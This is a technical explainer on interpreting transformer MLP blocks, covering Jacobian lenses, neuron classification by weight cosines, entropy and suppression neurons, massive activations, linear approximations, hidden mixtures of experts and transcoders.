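In July 2026 Anthropic researchers introduced a lens that does include the later layers, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The Jacobian of a function is the matrix that says how a small change in its input changes its output. Here the function is everything that the model does between layer ℓ and the final layer. The method has four steps:

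1. Run a prompt through the model and choose a position t. Compute the Jacobian that relates a small change in the stream at layer ℓ and position t to the resulting change in the final-layer stream, both at t and at every later position t′.
2. Average these matrices over all pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble training text. The result is one square matrix for the layer, J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, where h is the stream.
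3. Multiply the vector of interest by J_ℓ, which gives its average first-order effect on the final stream.
4. Normalise the result, multiply it by W_U and rank the tokens.

A neuron's token scores before normalisation are W_U J_ℓ w, where w is the neuron's output vector. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, these are the logit lens scores.

The averaging separates a vector's general effect on what the model says from its effect in one particular prompt. For example, in a prompt that asks for the first letter of a capital city, pushing the stream towards "Dublin" might mainly make "D" more likely. The direction would have that effect in few other prompts, so the average would keep the general tendency to say "Dublin". The later positions matter because a model may represent a concept several words before mentioning it.

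In the toy example, suppose that the later layers on average take twice the stream's second coordinate and add it to the first. J_ℓ then has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and it turns the output vector (−0.5, 1) into (1.5, 1):

| Token | Logit lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Dublin | 1 | 1 |
| Cork | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The token at the bottom of the first ranking is at the top of the second. The logit lens correctly computes the vector's direct effect on the logits but does not measure its larger effect through later layers.

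When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens applied to its residual stream returned words such as "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers list several limits. In roughly the first third of the model, the rankings are noisy and mostly uninterpretable, so the method reduces the problem of early layers without solving it. The basic version covers only concepts that are a single token in the vocabulary. It is also a linear approximation averaged over many contexts, so a neuron whose output has opposite effects in two common contexts could appear to do nothing.

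Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) explain that some of the noise comes from the average itself, because the original lens gives every position equal weight even though some have very noisy gradients. Their October refinement, the J++ lens, groups each layer's activations into clusters and fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster. It then combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which in practice mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. It also changes the rule for passing gradients backwards through the network and filters out spurious tokens. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the original lens without other changes. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, though they present the work as preliminary.

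Fitting a lens requires computing many Jacobians, but others can then reuse the fitted matrices. The interpretability platform Neuronpedia offers fitted Jacobian lenses for 36 models, the largest being a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

Gerstner and Schütze instead compare a neuron's output vector with its own gate and up weights. They use the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. This method needs no vocabulary or text, covers every neuron and takes less than a minute per model.

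Gerstner and Schütze sort neurons into six classes by two cosines, treating anything between −0.5 and 0.5 as near zero. For the gate and output vectors, only the cosine's absolute value matters, because of the sign symmetry described in the first section. The shares in the last column are for the 352,256 neurons of OLMo-7B. They include variants that Gerstner and Schütze call atypical, where the angle between the gate and up weights isn't the one expected for the class.

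| Class | Up and output | Gate and output | What the neuron does when its gate is open | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Similar | Aligned | Adds more of the direction it detects | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | Similar | Near zero | Strengthens the up direction, whichever sign it has | 34.7% |
| Depletion | Opposite | Aligned | Removes some of the direction it detects | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite | Near zero | Weakens the up direction, whichever sign it has | 3.5% |
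| Proportional change | Near zero | Aligned | Adds or removes the gate direction, in proportion to the up term | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | Near zero | Near zero | Writes a direction unlike either of the two it reads | 54.6% |

The toy neuron, with gate weights (1, 0) and up weights (0, 1), has a cosine of 0.89 between its up and output vectors and −0.45 between its gate and output vectors, so it is a conditional enrichment neuron. At x = (2, 1), it changes the stream to (1.12, 2.76). The label captures the growth in the up coordinate from 1 to 2.76 but leaves out the 44 per cent fall in the gate coordinate, from 2 to 1.12. A neuron with the same weights in the next layer would therefore have a less open gate.

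At x = (2, −1) the activation is negative and the same neuron increases the gate coordinate to 2.88, so whether it erases its trigger depends on the sign of the up term. With an output vector of (−1.14, 1), the neuron would remove the gate coordinate completely at x = (2, 1), but both its cosines would be large enough to classify it as an atypical enrichment neuron. The classes summarize the weights, so a claim about erasure also requires the activations.

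A clearer case of erasure is the "again" neuron from the previous section, a depletion neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B. Its up and output vectors have a cosine of −0.85, and it lowers the logit of "again" when its activation is positive. The activation is often positive on punctuation before "meanwhile" or "instead". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the neuron removes "again" as a similar but wrong candidate. An orthogonal output neuron in the same model promotes "there" in response to words such as "here" and "therein", and it activates most strongly on "here or".

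The cutoff of 0.5 strongly affects the shares. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 is far above what random vectors would give, but a neuron with that value still counts as orthogonal. When Gerstner and Schütze plotted the neurons of each layer, the ones classed as orthogonal did not gather around zero, and many belonged to the same clusters as the enrichment neurons. Their example of conditional depletion, a neuron that promotes "these" where the context suggests "these days", has a gate cosine of −0.4992, which is within 0.001 of the cutoff for the unconditional class.

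Cosines close to 1 are almost as rare as true zeros, so a neuron seldom just amplifies what it detects. It usually writes a related direction. For example, a neuron might detect "Ireland" and add something closer to "Dublin".

In all 12 models they examined, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, the median cosine between the up and output vectors is positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. In Llama 3.2 3B, a quarter of all neurons fall outside the orthogonal class, rising to half in layers 7 to 11, and more than 80 per cent of these are conditional enrichment neurons. In the last layers, the few neurons outside the orthogonal class are mostly proportional change or depletion neurons. Some models, including OLMo, also have many conditional depletion neurons in the later-middle layers.

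Gerstner and Schütze suspect that the early-middle neurons add attributes related to what the stream already represents, while the late ones remove attributes that aren't needed to predict the next token. This explanation fits the pattern, but they had not yet tested it by ablation. The pattern also doesn't extend to all transformers. In GPT-2, which has plain MLP blocks, neurons that write against their own input direction occur mostly in the earlier layers. Gerstner and Schütze's six main case studies are of neurons in the last few layers with unusually clear token lists, so they provide little evidence about what a typical conditional enrichment neuron in layer 8 adds.

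### Neurons that suppress tokens or switch off attention heads

Some neurons mainly make a set of tokens less likely. To find them, Gerstner and Schütze adapted a scheme that Gurnee and colleagues had developed for GPT-2. The scheme computes the cosine between a neuron's output vector and each row of the unembedding matrix. Most of these cosines are small, but a prediction neuron has a few positive outliers, and a suppression neuron has a few negative ones. With a very strict threshold, the scheme identifies 1,319 prediction neurons and 410 suppression neurons in OLMo-7B, most of them in the final layers.

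The distinction between promotion and suppression is less reliable for gated neurons, because a negative activation turns suppression into promotion. Gerstner and Schütze guessed the activation's usual sign from the angle between the gate and up weights, but warn that this is not very trustworthy. In GPT-2, suppression neurons seemed to be active when a token they suppress was plausible but not certain. If this is right, a description based on such a neuron's top-activating examples would tend to name the words it makes less likely.

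Some neurons also act on attention. Many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text when they have no useful information to move, and a head in that state has almost no effect. An attention deactivation neuron has an output vector that pushes a particular head towards this state. This stops the head from moving information, so a list of tokens is the wrong way to describe the neuron.

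### Neurons that regulate confidence

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, so high entropy means low confidence. A few neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, change the entropy with little effect on which token is most likely. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work.

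These neurons first drew attention because their output vectors are unusually long, yet multiplying these vectors by the unembedding matrix gives nearly the same value for every token. Training penalises large weights, so a long vector with no use should have shrunk. Stolfo and colleagues therefore looked for an indirect effect through the normalisation that the whole stream passes through just before the unembedding.

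Suppose, for example, that the final stream is (4, 2, 0), that token A's logit comes from the first coordinate and token B's from the second, and that no token uses the third. RMSNorm divides the stream by 2.58, which gives logits of 1.55 and 0.77, so A has a probability of 68 per cent. Now a neuron adds 6 to the third coordinate. The first two coordinates stay the same, but the divisor grows to 4.32, so the logits fall to 0.93 and 0.46 and A's probability drops to 61 per cent.

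Real models have such unused directions. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, and Stolfo and colleagues found that about a dozen of them have almost no influence on any logit. Six neurons in its last layer write almost exclusively to those directions.

To show that the effect goes through the normalisation, they ablated each neuron twice, setting its activation to the average over 25,600 tokens of web text. In one version, they let the normalisation's divisor change as usual. In the other, they held it at its value from before the ablation. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the model's loss changed by about the same amount in both versions. For the six entropy neurons, the change was much smaller with the divisor held fixed, in some cases a small fraction of the full effect. In the calculation above, holding the divisor at 2.58 would make the neuron's effect exactly zero.

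Researchers have found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found two, both conditional depletion neurons in the last layer. Such a neuron would shrink whatever is already in the unused directions, reducing the divisor and making the model more confident.

Stolfo and colleagues found that entropy neurons lower the model's confidence when a passage repeats earlier text. In such passages, some attention heads strongly predict that the repetition will continue, and the lower confidence limits the penalty if it doesn't.

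Token-frequency neurons instead regulate confidence by raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency in the training data. If "the" is 50,000 times as common as "otter", their log frequencies differ by 10.8, so a neuron that adds 0.1 times the log frequency raises "the" by 1.08 relative to "otter" and roughly triples its odds. A large enough addition moves the prediction towards the overall token frequencies, a sensible fallback when the context gives little help. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, whose training data are public, predictions with higher entropy were closer to these frequencies. Ablations similar to the ones above showed that much of the effect of five neurons in its last layer came from the frequency direction.

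Methods that describe a neuron's output by its top tokens work poorly for both kinds. Sorting the scores always produces a top ten, but for an entropy neuron the ranking reflects only tiny differences in score, and for a token-frequency neuron the list would tend to contain very common or very rare tokens with no shared topic.

### Whether an output vector means the same in every layer

Even if a neuron does promote a concept, that description might hold only in its own layer. Researchers have often found that representations change from one layer to the next, and Shone and Dunlap list this as one of three observations that turned the field away from neurons. If this were also true of output vectors, we would need to translate between layers to compare a neuron in layer 10 with one in layer 20.

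Their second finding is that neurons write in an approximately fixed basis, so an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They read the vectors with the Jacobian lens and tested the idea by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. A moved vector passes through a different set of later blocks. If its effect on the model's output stays similar, both sets of blocks must respond to its direction in similar ways.

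It is plausible that directions in the residual stream keep their meaning across blocks, because the transformer's design leaves old contributions in the stream. If the meanings changed at every step, the model would have to keep removing or translating those contributions to prevent later blocks from processing them incorrectly.

A fixed basis doesn't make the logit lens reliable in early layers. A direction can have the same meaning throughout the middle layers without lining up with the right row of the unembedding matrix, because the last layers still have to turn it into token scores. This fits the Anthropic researchers' observation that Jacobian-lens readings switch from concepts to the predicted next token in the final few layers. The words "roughly" and "most" in the finding also matter, because the lenses disagree in the first and last layers.

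More evidence comes from steering, which means adding a vector to the stream by hand to change a model's behaviour. In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", because its activation determines when and how strongly the model adds a fixed direction. They chose neurons based on each neuron's top texts, automatic description and Jacobian-lens reading, then steered open-weight models with the neurons' output vectors. These worked about as well as vectors trained for steering. This is better evidence than a token list, because the predicted meaning had to appear in the model's behaviour, but it covers only neurons that looked promising beforehand.

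### One vector with four effects

All of this assumes that a direction has one meaning and that adding more of the direction strengthens that meaning. This assumption is part of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions in a model's activation space. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026), published in the same month as Shone and Dunlap's results, reports two experiments that go against the hypothesis.

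In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector that steered the model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of these tasks was answering in a negative tone. In the second, two vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards a third, unrelated task. So increasing a vector's strength doesn't necessarily produce more of the same concept, and adding two vectors doesn't necessarily combine their meanings.

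This matters for neurons because they add their output vectors at very different strengths. For example, the activation of the OLMo-7B neuron that promotes "well" ranges from −3.7 to 18.6 across examples. Neither lens could detect a change of meaning between a weak and a strong activation, because both multiply the output vector by fixed matrices. Doubling the vector doubles every score and doesn't change their ranking.

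One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are artificial. Gradient descent searched for vectors with these odd properties, so the result shows that such directions exist but not that models use them. Hewitt replies that vectors from sparse autoencoders or from averaged activations are no more natural, and challenges critics to define naturalness in a way that avoids the counterexamples. MLP neurons allow at least a partial answer, because the model itself adds their output vectors and anyone can record the range of strengths it uses. Hewitt's four strengths would be a problem for a given neuron only if several of them fell within that range.

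Hewitt also accepts that some directions may behave linearly, and the steering results suggest that many well-chosen output vectors do. But giving an output vector a single label is a hypothesis about its effect across a range of activations. A researcher can test this by setting the neuron to weak, typical and strong values from its normal range and checking whether the effect changes only in size. The experiment with two vectors raises a harder problem, because an MLP block adds thousands of output vectors to the stream at once.

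## How a whole MLP block changes the residual stream

The contributions of a block's neurons partly cancel, so their sum can be small even when many neurons are active. Researchers can study this sum without interpreting individual neurons by comparing it with the residual stream to which it is added.

### Parallel and perpendicular updates

Any update Δ to a stream x splits into a part along x and a part at right angles to it:

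α = (Δ · x) / |x|²

Δ_par = α x

Δ_perp = Δ − α x

x_next = (1 + α) x + Δ_perp

The parallel part only makes the stream longer or shorter. With α = 0.1, for example, everything already in the stream grows by 10 per cent. The perpendicular part changes the stream's direction.

The gated neuron from the first section can serve as a block with a single neuron. At x = (−1, 1) it adds (0.13, −0.27), so α is −0.40 / 2 = −0.20. The parallel part is (0.20, −0.20) and the perpendicular part is only (−0.07, −0.07), so the update mostly weakens what is already in the stream. At x = (2, 1) the neuron adds (−0.88, 1.76). This update's dot product with x is zero, so it is purely perpendicular and turns the stream by 41 degrees.

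In the second case, the update has no parallel part, but it still removes 44 per cent of the first coordinate. So perpendicular updates, which people often describe as adding something new, can also remove some of what is already there.

*Revisiting Residual Connections* (2025) used this split, and He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, tested how much a trained model depends on each part. Removing the parallel part of the MLP updates in Qwen3-0.6B raised the loss by 0.12, while removing the perpendicular part raised it by 15.96. The second result is worse than guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 150,000 tokens, which would give a loss of about 12.

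The two removals differ greatly in size, though. In the same model's attention outputs, the parallel part had about 25 per cent of the update's length. If the MLP outputs are similar, removing the perpendicular part deletes nearly the whole update, so the model's failure is unsurprising. A second experiment, on Qwen3-1.7B, is more informative because He and colleagues rescaled each part gradually. Perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose steeply after even small changes to the perpendicular part. Shrinking the parallel part had much less effect, but perplexity rose quickly when they enlarged that part or reversed its sign.

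### Why the same update matters less in a longer stream

Without its learned constants, RMSNorm gives every block an input of length √d, where d is the number of dimensions. The stream's length therefore doesn't affect the block's output, but it does affect how far that output turns the stream. The update turns it by an angle θ, where

tan θ = |Δ_perp| / ((1 + α) |x|)

A perpendicular update of length 1 turns a stream of length 2 by 27 degrees and a stream of length 10 by 6 degrees.

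He and colleagues find parallel updates puzzling because the residual connection already preserves the stream's direction on its own. These updates may be useful because they change the stream's length, and a block that lengthens the stream reduces the relative effect of every later update, while one that shortens it increases that effect.

The residual stream usually gets longer with depth. As Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) explain in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, all attention and MLP blocks add vectors of about the same expected length at the start of training. If each update is perpendicular to the total so far, the stream's length grows with the square root of the number of updates. After 4 updates of length 1 the stream has length 2, and after 100 it has length 10. Training could compensate for this growth by enlarging the weights of later layers, but most models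 are trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compared 16 models, including Qwen3.5 models of up to 27 billion parameters, and found that the updates of different layers are correlated, so the square-root rule is only a baseline.

### Update sizes and angles by depth

Csordás and colleagues measured these quantities in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten grade-school maths problems. The updates stayed fairly large relative to the stream through the first half of the model, shrank sharply around the middle, and grew again in the last few layers. Attention updates shrank more than MLP updates around the middle.

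The cosine between the update and the stream also changed sign around the middle. It was close to zero in the first layer, then mostly positive for a while, then mostly negative for the rest of the first half, and positive in the second half. Csordás and colleagues interpret negative values as erasing features and positive values as strengthening them. They warn that this interpretation may not hold for features in superposition, and that the cosine does not reflect new features that a block adds while it strengthens or erases old ones.

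This is compatible with Gerstner and Schütze's finding that neurons tend to strengthen what they detect in the early-middle layers and weaken it in the final layers. They compared each neuron's output vector with its own reading weights, whereas Csordás and colleagues compared the whole update with the whole stream. A late neuron can remove "again" from the stream while the block's total update still points roughly in the stream's direction.

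All block-level measures show how much the residual stream changed, but not which concept changed. For example, two updates could have the same length and the same angle to the stream, even though one promotes "Dublin" and the other promotes "Cork".

### What blocks at different depths contribute

According to a common account, an MLP block's role depends on its depth: early blocks combine word pieces into representations of whole words, middle blocks add related information, and late blocks sharpen or suppress candidate predictions. The evidence is strongest for the late blocks.

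Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the updates of all later layers changed. The updates changed considerably when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model and little when it was in the second half, although the effect on the final prediction was about the same. Skipping a second-half layer only at earlier positions had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. From about the middle onwards, the logit lens's top five tokens also increasingly match the model's final top five. These results suggest that the second half adjusts the prediction for the current token, while the first half produces information that other layers and positions use.

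These experiments removed attention and MLP together. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, tried to separate them by suppressing attention's contribution from a chosen layer onwards in a GPT-style model. Predictions generally changed less when the suppression started later, although the depth at which this happened varied by token. They conclude that the later MLP blocks mainly refine each token locally. That is plausible, since little besides the MLP remains once attention stops mattering, but the MLP's role is inferred because the experiment measured only the role of attention.

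The skipping results show that other positions use what the middle blocks add, but don't show what that is. The clearest examples of what these blocks add come from factual recall, covered in "Case study: recalling facts".

Block-level ablations give less support to the account that early blocks join word pieces, though they do show that the first MLP can be critical. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, replaced individual MLP blocks with their best linear approximations. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing the first block raised perplexity by 513 per cent, while the smallest increase, from replacing the block in layer 10, was 1.9 per cent. In GPT-2 Large, no replacement raised perplexity by more than 3.7 per cent. But a large increase doesn't show that the block was joining word pieces, because an early block may be indispensable for reasons unrelated to words.

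### Massive activations

In many models, a few coordinates of the stream become enormous at a few tokens, often including the first. Researchers call these values massive activations, although they are entries of the residual stream, not neuron activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them to one or two early blocks, usually MLPs. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP of layer 2 creates them and the MLP of layer 31 cancels them by adding similar values of opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, layer 7 creates them and layers 35 and 36 cancel them. The blocks in between change these coordinates a hundred to a thousand times less.

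The mechanism, which Sun and colleagues worked out in Llama 2 7B, depends on gated neurons of an unusual kind. Most neurons have nearly perpendicular gate and up weights, but in these the two are almost parallel. With the gate wide open, the activation is the product of two nearly proportional dot products, so it grows with the square of the stream's component along one direction, s. Each affected coordinate k of the block's output is then about

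λ_k (s · x)² = λ_k d cos² θ

where x is the normalised input, θ is the angle between x and s, and λ_k is a large constant computed from the weights. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 dimensions. A random input has a cosine of about 0.016 with s, which makes d cos² θ about 1. With a cosine of 0.5 it is 1,024. Few tokens come close enough to s to trigger the effect. Because the affected coordinates share almost the same s, they grow together and in fixed proportions.

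Normalisation then makes the stream at such a token nearly constant. If two coordinates are 1,000 and the other 4,094 are about 1, RMSNorm scales the two to about 45 and the others to about 0.05. Later blocks receive almost the same input at this token whatever the text, and many idle attention heads put their weight on it, which makes it an attention sink.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) tested the connection in Llama 3 8B by zeroing the first MLP's output at the start token only. The start token's vector in the residual stream then stayed at most twice as long as other tokens' vectors, whereas it normally grows to at least a hundred times their length. The share of heads with a sink fell to zero from the normal 85 to 100 per cent. The ablation also stopped a text's vectors from collapsing onto very few directions in the middle layers, which normally happens because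 one vector is far longer than the rest.

Llama 3 8B learned to build its attention sinks with massive activations, but a transformer with a different design can learn to build them another way. Sun and colleagues found that arranging normalisation differently can suppress the massive activations without removing the sinks, and that suppressing either one need not make the model worse at predicting text.

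### How close a block is to a linear function

If an MLP block were linear, one matrix would describe it completely. To measure how close the block is to linear, a researcher records its inputs x and outputs y on a body of text and computes the matrix W and vector b that minimise the average of |y − (Wx + b)|². The researcher then calculates R², the share of the output's variance that the fit explains on new text.

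Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, did this for all 36 MLP blocks of three small models. R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.996 and often differed greatly between neighbouring blocks. GPT-2 and Pythia-160M have the same size and nonlinearity but very different R² profiles, so the architecture doesn't determine how linear a block is. The profiles hardly changed when Whipp used a novel or a book of maths puzzles instead of Wikipedia.

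Whipp also put each linear fit into the model in place of the original block. The table shows some of the results, with blocks numbered from 0:

| Model | Block | R² of linear fit | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 0.67 | 5.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 0 | 0.92 | 52 |
| Pythia-160M | 1 | 0.45 | 63 |
| Pythia-160M | 10 | 0.86 | 12 |
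| llama-160m | 0 | 0.96 | 76 |
| llama-160m | 3 | 0.98 | 40 |
| llama-160m | 10 | 0.56 | 8.8 |

The quality of a fit doesn't reliably predict how much the model suffers when the fit replaces the block, and even a good fit can ruin the model. In two blocks of the larger TinyLlama-1.1B, by contrast, R² was only 0.04 to 0.07, yet replacing either block with its fit raised perplexity by 3 to 5 points, from 19.8.

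One reason is that R² gives most weight to the coordinates that vary most. The fit to GPT-2's block 2 has an R² of 0.996 overall, but 0.16 for the median output coordinate. Nearly all the variance lies along a single direction, which the fit predicts well. A block that writes massive activations would produce this pattern. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found that, in a model with 768 dimensions, keeping only the 8 directions with the most variance preserved 95 per cent of the variance but raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) similarly found that a simple function of each token's own vector reproduces much of a whole layer's update, but the part that matters most for the output is concentrated in the remainder.

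Balogh concludes from the replacements that did little harm in GPT-2 that much of the nonlinearity is unnecessary. The title's claim goes further than the evidence, because replacing one block at a time leaves all the others working normally, and the damage can compound. When *Variance Is Not Importance* replaced five whole layers of Mistral 7B in sequence, R² fell from 0.94 to 0.60 and perplexity rose by 151, because each replacement changed the inputs for which the next one had been fitted. Balogh also reports that a version of GPT-2 Medium with some linear blocks had 17.3 per cent lower perplexity than the original after further training. Further training alone lowered perplexity by 14.8 per cent, so most of that gain did not come from linearity.

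Balogh's study shows that the need for nonlinearity depends on context. For each token, Balogh averaged the harm done by linearising a block wherever that token occurs. These averages had a correlation of only 0.04 between two sets of Wikipedia articles.

### The local Jacobian and polynomial approximations

A linear fit covers all inputs with one matrix. The block's Jacobian instead describes how it responds to small changes around one particular input. For a plain MLP block it is

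J(x) = W_out D(x) W_in

where D(x) is a diagonal matrix with the slope of f for each neuron. With ReLU the slope is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, so the Jacobian is exact until some neuron switches on or off. With smooth or gated neurons it is exact only for infinitely small changes.

In the toy example, the neuron has an activation of 1.76 at x = (2, 1), with a gradient of (1.09, 1.76). If x moves to (2.1, 1), the gradient predicts 1.87, which is correct to two decimal places. If x moves to (−2, 1), it predicts −2.60, but the gate closes and the true value is −0.24. The share of a block's behaviour that the Jacobian recovers therefore depends on how far the input moves, so it makes no sense to quote a single figure. Once normalisation is included, the Jacobian times x is practically zero, because lengthening the residual stream vector doesn't change the block's output.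 The next section discusses transcoders, which have simpler Jacobians.

Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive approximations from the weights, using only the mean and covariance of the inputs. They assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. The input to each neuron's nonlinearity is then Gaussian too, and the coefficients of the best-fitting polynomial reduce to integrals that can be solved exactly or computed numerically. For a plain block, the best linear approximation turns out to have the matrix

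W_out E[D(x)] W_in

where E is the average over inputs. This is the average of the local Jacobians. With ReLU, each neuron counts in proportion to how often it is active.

A ReLU neuron whose input z follows a standard normal distribution is active half the time. The best linear approximation to its output is 0.4 + 0.5z, which explains 73 per cent of the variance. The best quadratic approximation, about 0.2 + 0.5z + 0.2z², explains 97 per cent.

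Belrose and Rigg report a similar figure for a whole network, with quadratic approximations explaining over 95 per cent of the variance. But the network is a small classifier of handwritten digits, and they had to refine the quadratic by gradient descent because the exact solution required too much computation. They also used their linear approximation to find directions that the network depends on. Removing the approximation's four most important directions from the images reduced the network's accuracy to below 50 per cent, and removing all ten reduced it to near chance, although people could still read the digits.

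It is unclear how well quadratic functions approximate MLP blocks in language models. Whipp added a quadratic term of rank 16 to each linear fit, and the median gain in R² was below 0.01. Whipp suggests that what the fits still miss is either of higher order or spread over many components, but the test can't distinguish the two. In a gated block, each neuron with an open gate computes roughly a product of two dot products, and llama-160m has 3,072 neurons per block. A term of rank 16 would miss most of those products even if the block were exactly quadratic.

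### Does a dense block contain hidden experts?

An MLP block can be far from linear overall and still do something simple on each input. Boix-Adsera (2025) proposes in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* that dense MLP blocks behave approximately like mixtures of experts, where only a small part of the computation matters for any one token.

Boix-Adsera trained small networks, called students, to imitate the middle MLP block of Pythia-70M, Gemma 3 270M and Pythia-410M. The training data were about four million input vectors recorded while each model processed Wikipedia articles. Each student was either a narrower dense MLP or a mixture of 10,000 or 100,000 single-neuron experts. In the mixtures, a router picked a few experts for each input, and a small shared MLP always ran. Boix-Adsera compared students with the same number of active neurons.

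The mixtures imitated the original blocks better. In Gemma 3 270M and Pythia-410M, some of them explained as much of the output's variance as a dense student with eight times as many active neurons.

A mixture with 100,000 experts also stores far more weights than a narrow dense student, which might be enough to explain its advantage. As the main control, Boix-Adsera repeated the training on random Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. The advantage almost disappeared, so the extra weights helped little when the inputs lacked the structure of real activations.

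Boix-Adsera's explanation is that real inputs are sparse combinations of a large set of directions, as the idea of superposition also suggests. In the simplest case, each input is one of d perpendicular directions and the block copies its input. A dense MLP needs at least d neurons for this, since its output must be able to point in d directions. A mixture needs d experts but runs only one at a time. Boix-Adsera proves that, for Gaussian inputs, a sparse mixture can't closely approximate even this copying function unless it activates at least d/2 neurons or has exponentially many combinations of experts.

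The argument works even for a block that only copies, so the hidden experts are as much a property of the inputs as of the MLP. The experiment also doesn't show that the original neurons fall into groups, because the students learned new neurons. How many of the original neurons matter for each token is a separate question, covered in "How far neurons correspond to single concepts". The tests cover only one block in each of three small models, and they measure explained variance without putting the students back into the model. Whipp's results show how much damage a replacement can do even when it explains 98 per cent of the variance.

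## Replacing an MLP block with a sparse learned approximation

Boix-Adsera trained networks to imitate MLP blocks in order to test an idea about the blocks' structure. More often, researchers train an imitation because it may be easier to interpret than the block itself. If a feature is a mixture of many neurons, explaining how it affects a later feature through an MLP block means tracking all of those neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A substitute whose hidden units are rarely active, each on one kind of input, would leave only a few units to explain per token. But what researchers learn from the substitute applies to the model only if the two compute their outputs in the same way.

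### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector x in two steps:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. Row i of W_enc is that feature's encoder vector, e_i, and column i of W_dec is its decoder vector, d_i. There are usually many times more features than dimensions. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity:

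|x − x̂|² + λ (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_n)

A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Many recent SAEs enforce sparsity directly instead. TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, and JumpReLU sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero.

Researchers have trained SAEs on the inputs, hidden activations and outputs of MLP blocks. Each SAE describes the network's activations at one point. A transcoder has the same architecture but is trained to predict the block's output from the block's input, so the first term of its loss becomes |MLP(x) − TC(x)|², where TC(x) is the transcoder's output.

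Suppose a block computes the absolute value of one coordinate. Its output is 2 whether the input is 2 or −2. An SAE trained on the output needs only one feature, which is active whenever the output is large. A transcoder needs two, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, and together they show how the block computes its output.

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders, which others had already proposed, on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They rated 50 random transcoder features and 50 SAE features from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which, and judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. Of the features they judged interpretable, 6 transcoder features and 16 SAE features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context. The samples are too small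 to show that either method is better, but the transcoder features did not seem harder to interpret.

### How the link between two features splits in two

The main advantage of transcoders is that they make the connection between two features simple to calculate. Suppose that transcoders have replaced all the MLP blocks. Feature i in an early layer adds z_i d_i to the residual stream. Feature j in a later layer takes the dot product of its encoder vector with the stream. The stream is a sum, so this dot product is also a sum, and the part that comes from feature i is

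z_i × (d_i · e_j)

The dot product of the two vectors depends only on trained weights, so only z_i changes with the input. For example, if d_i is (−0.5, 1) and e_j is (1, 1), the dot product is 0.5. When feature i has an activation z_i of 3, it contributes 1.5 to feature j. If feature j has a bias of −1 and receives nothing else, its activation is 0.5.

This split is impossible with SAEs on either side of an ordinary MLP block, because the effect of a feature before the block on a feature after it goes through the block's Jacobian, which changes from input to input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature in one sentence. From that observation alone, a researcher can't tell whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

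The fixed part can also link features to tokens. Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the embedding matrix scores every token by how much its embedding would directly activate the feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". These are parts of surnames, and finding this pattern did not require running the model on any text.

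The formula covers only the direct path through the residual stream. Feature i may also affect feature j through the attention heads and transcoders in between, and normalisation divides the stream by a number that depends on the input. Researchers usually hold the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their original values for the prompt. The direct effects are then exact, but they leave out any influence a feature has by changing the attention patterns or divisors.

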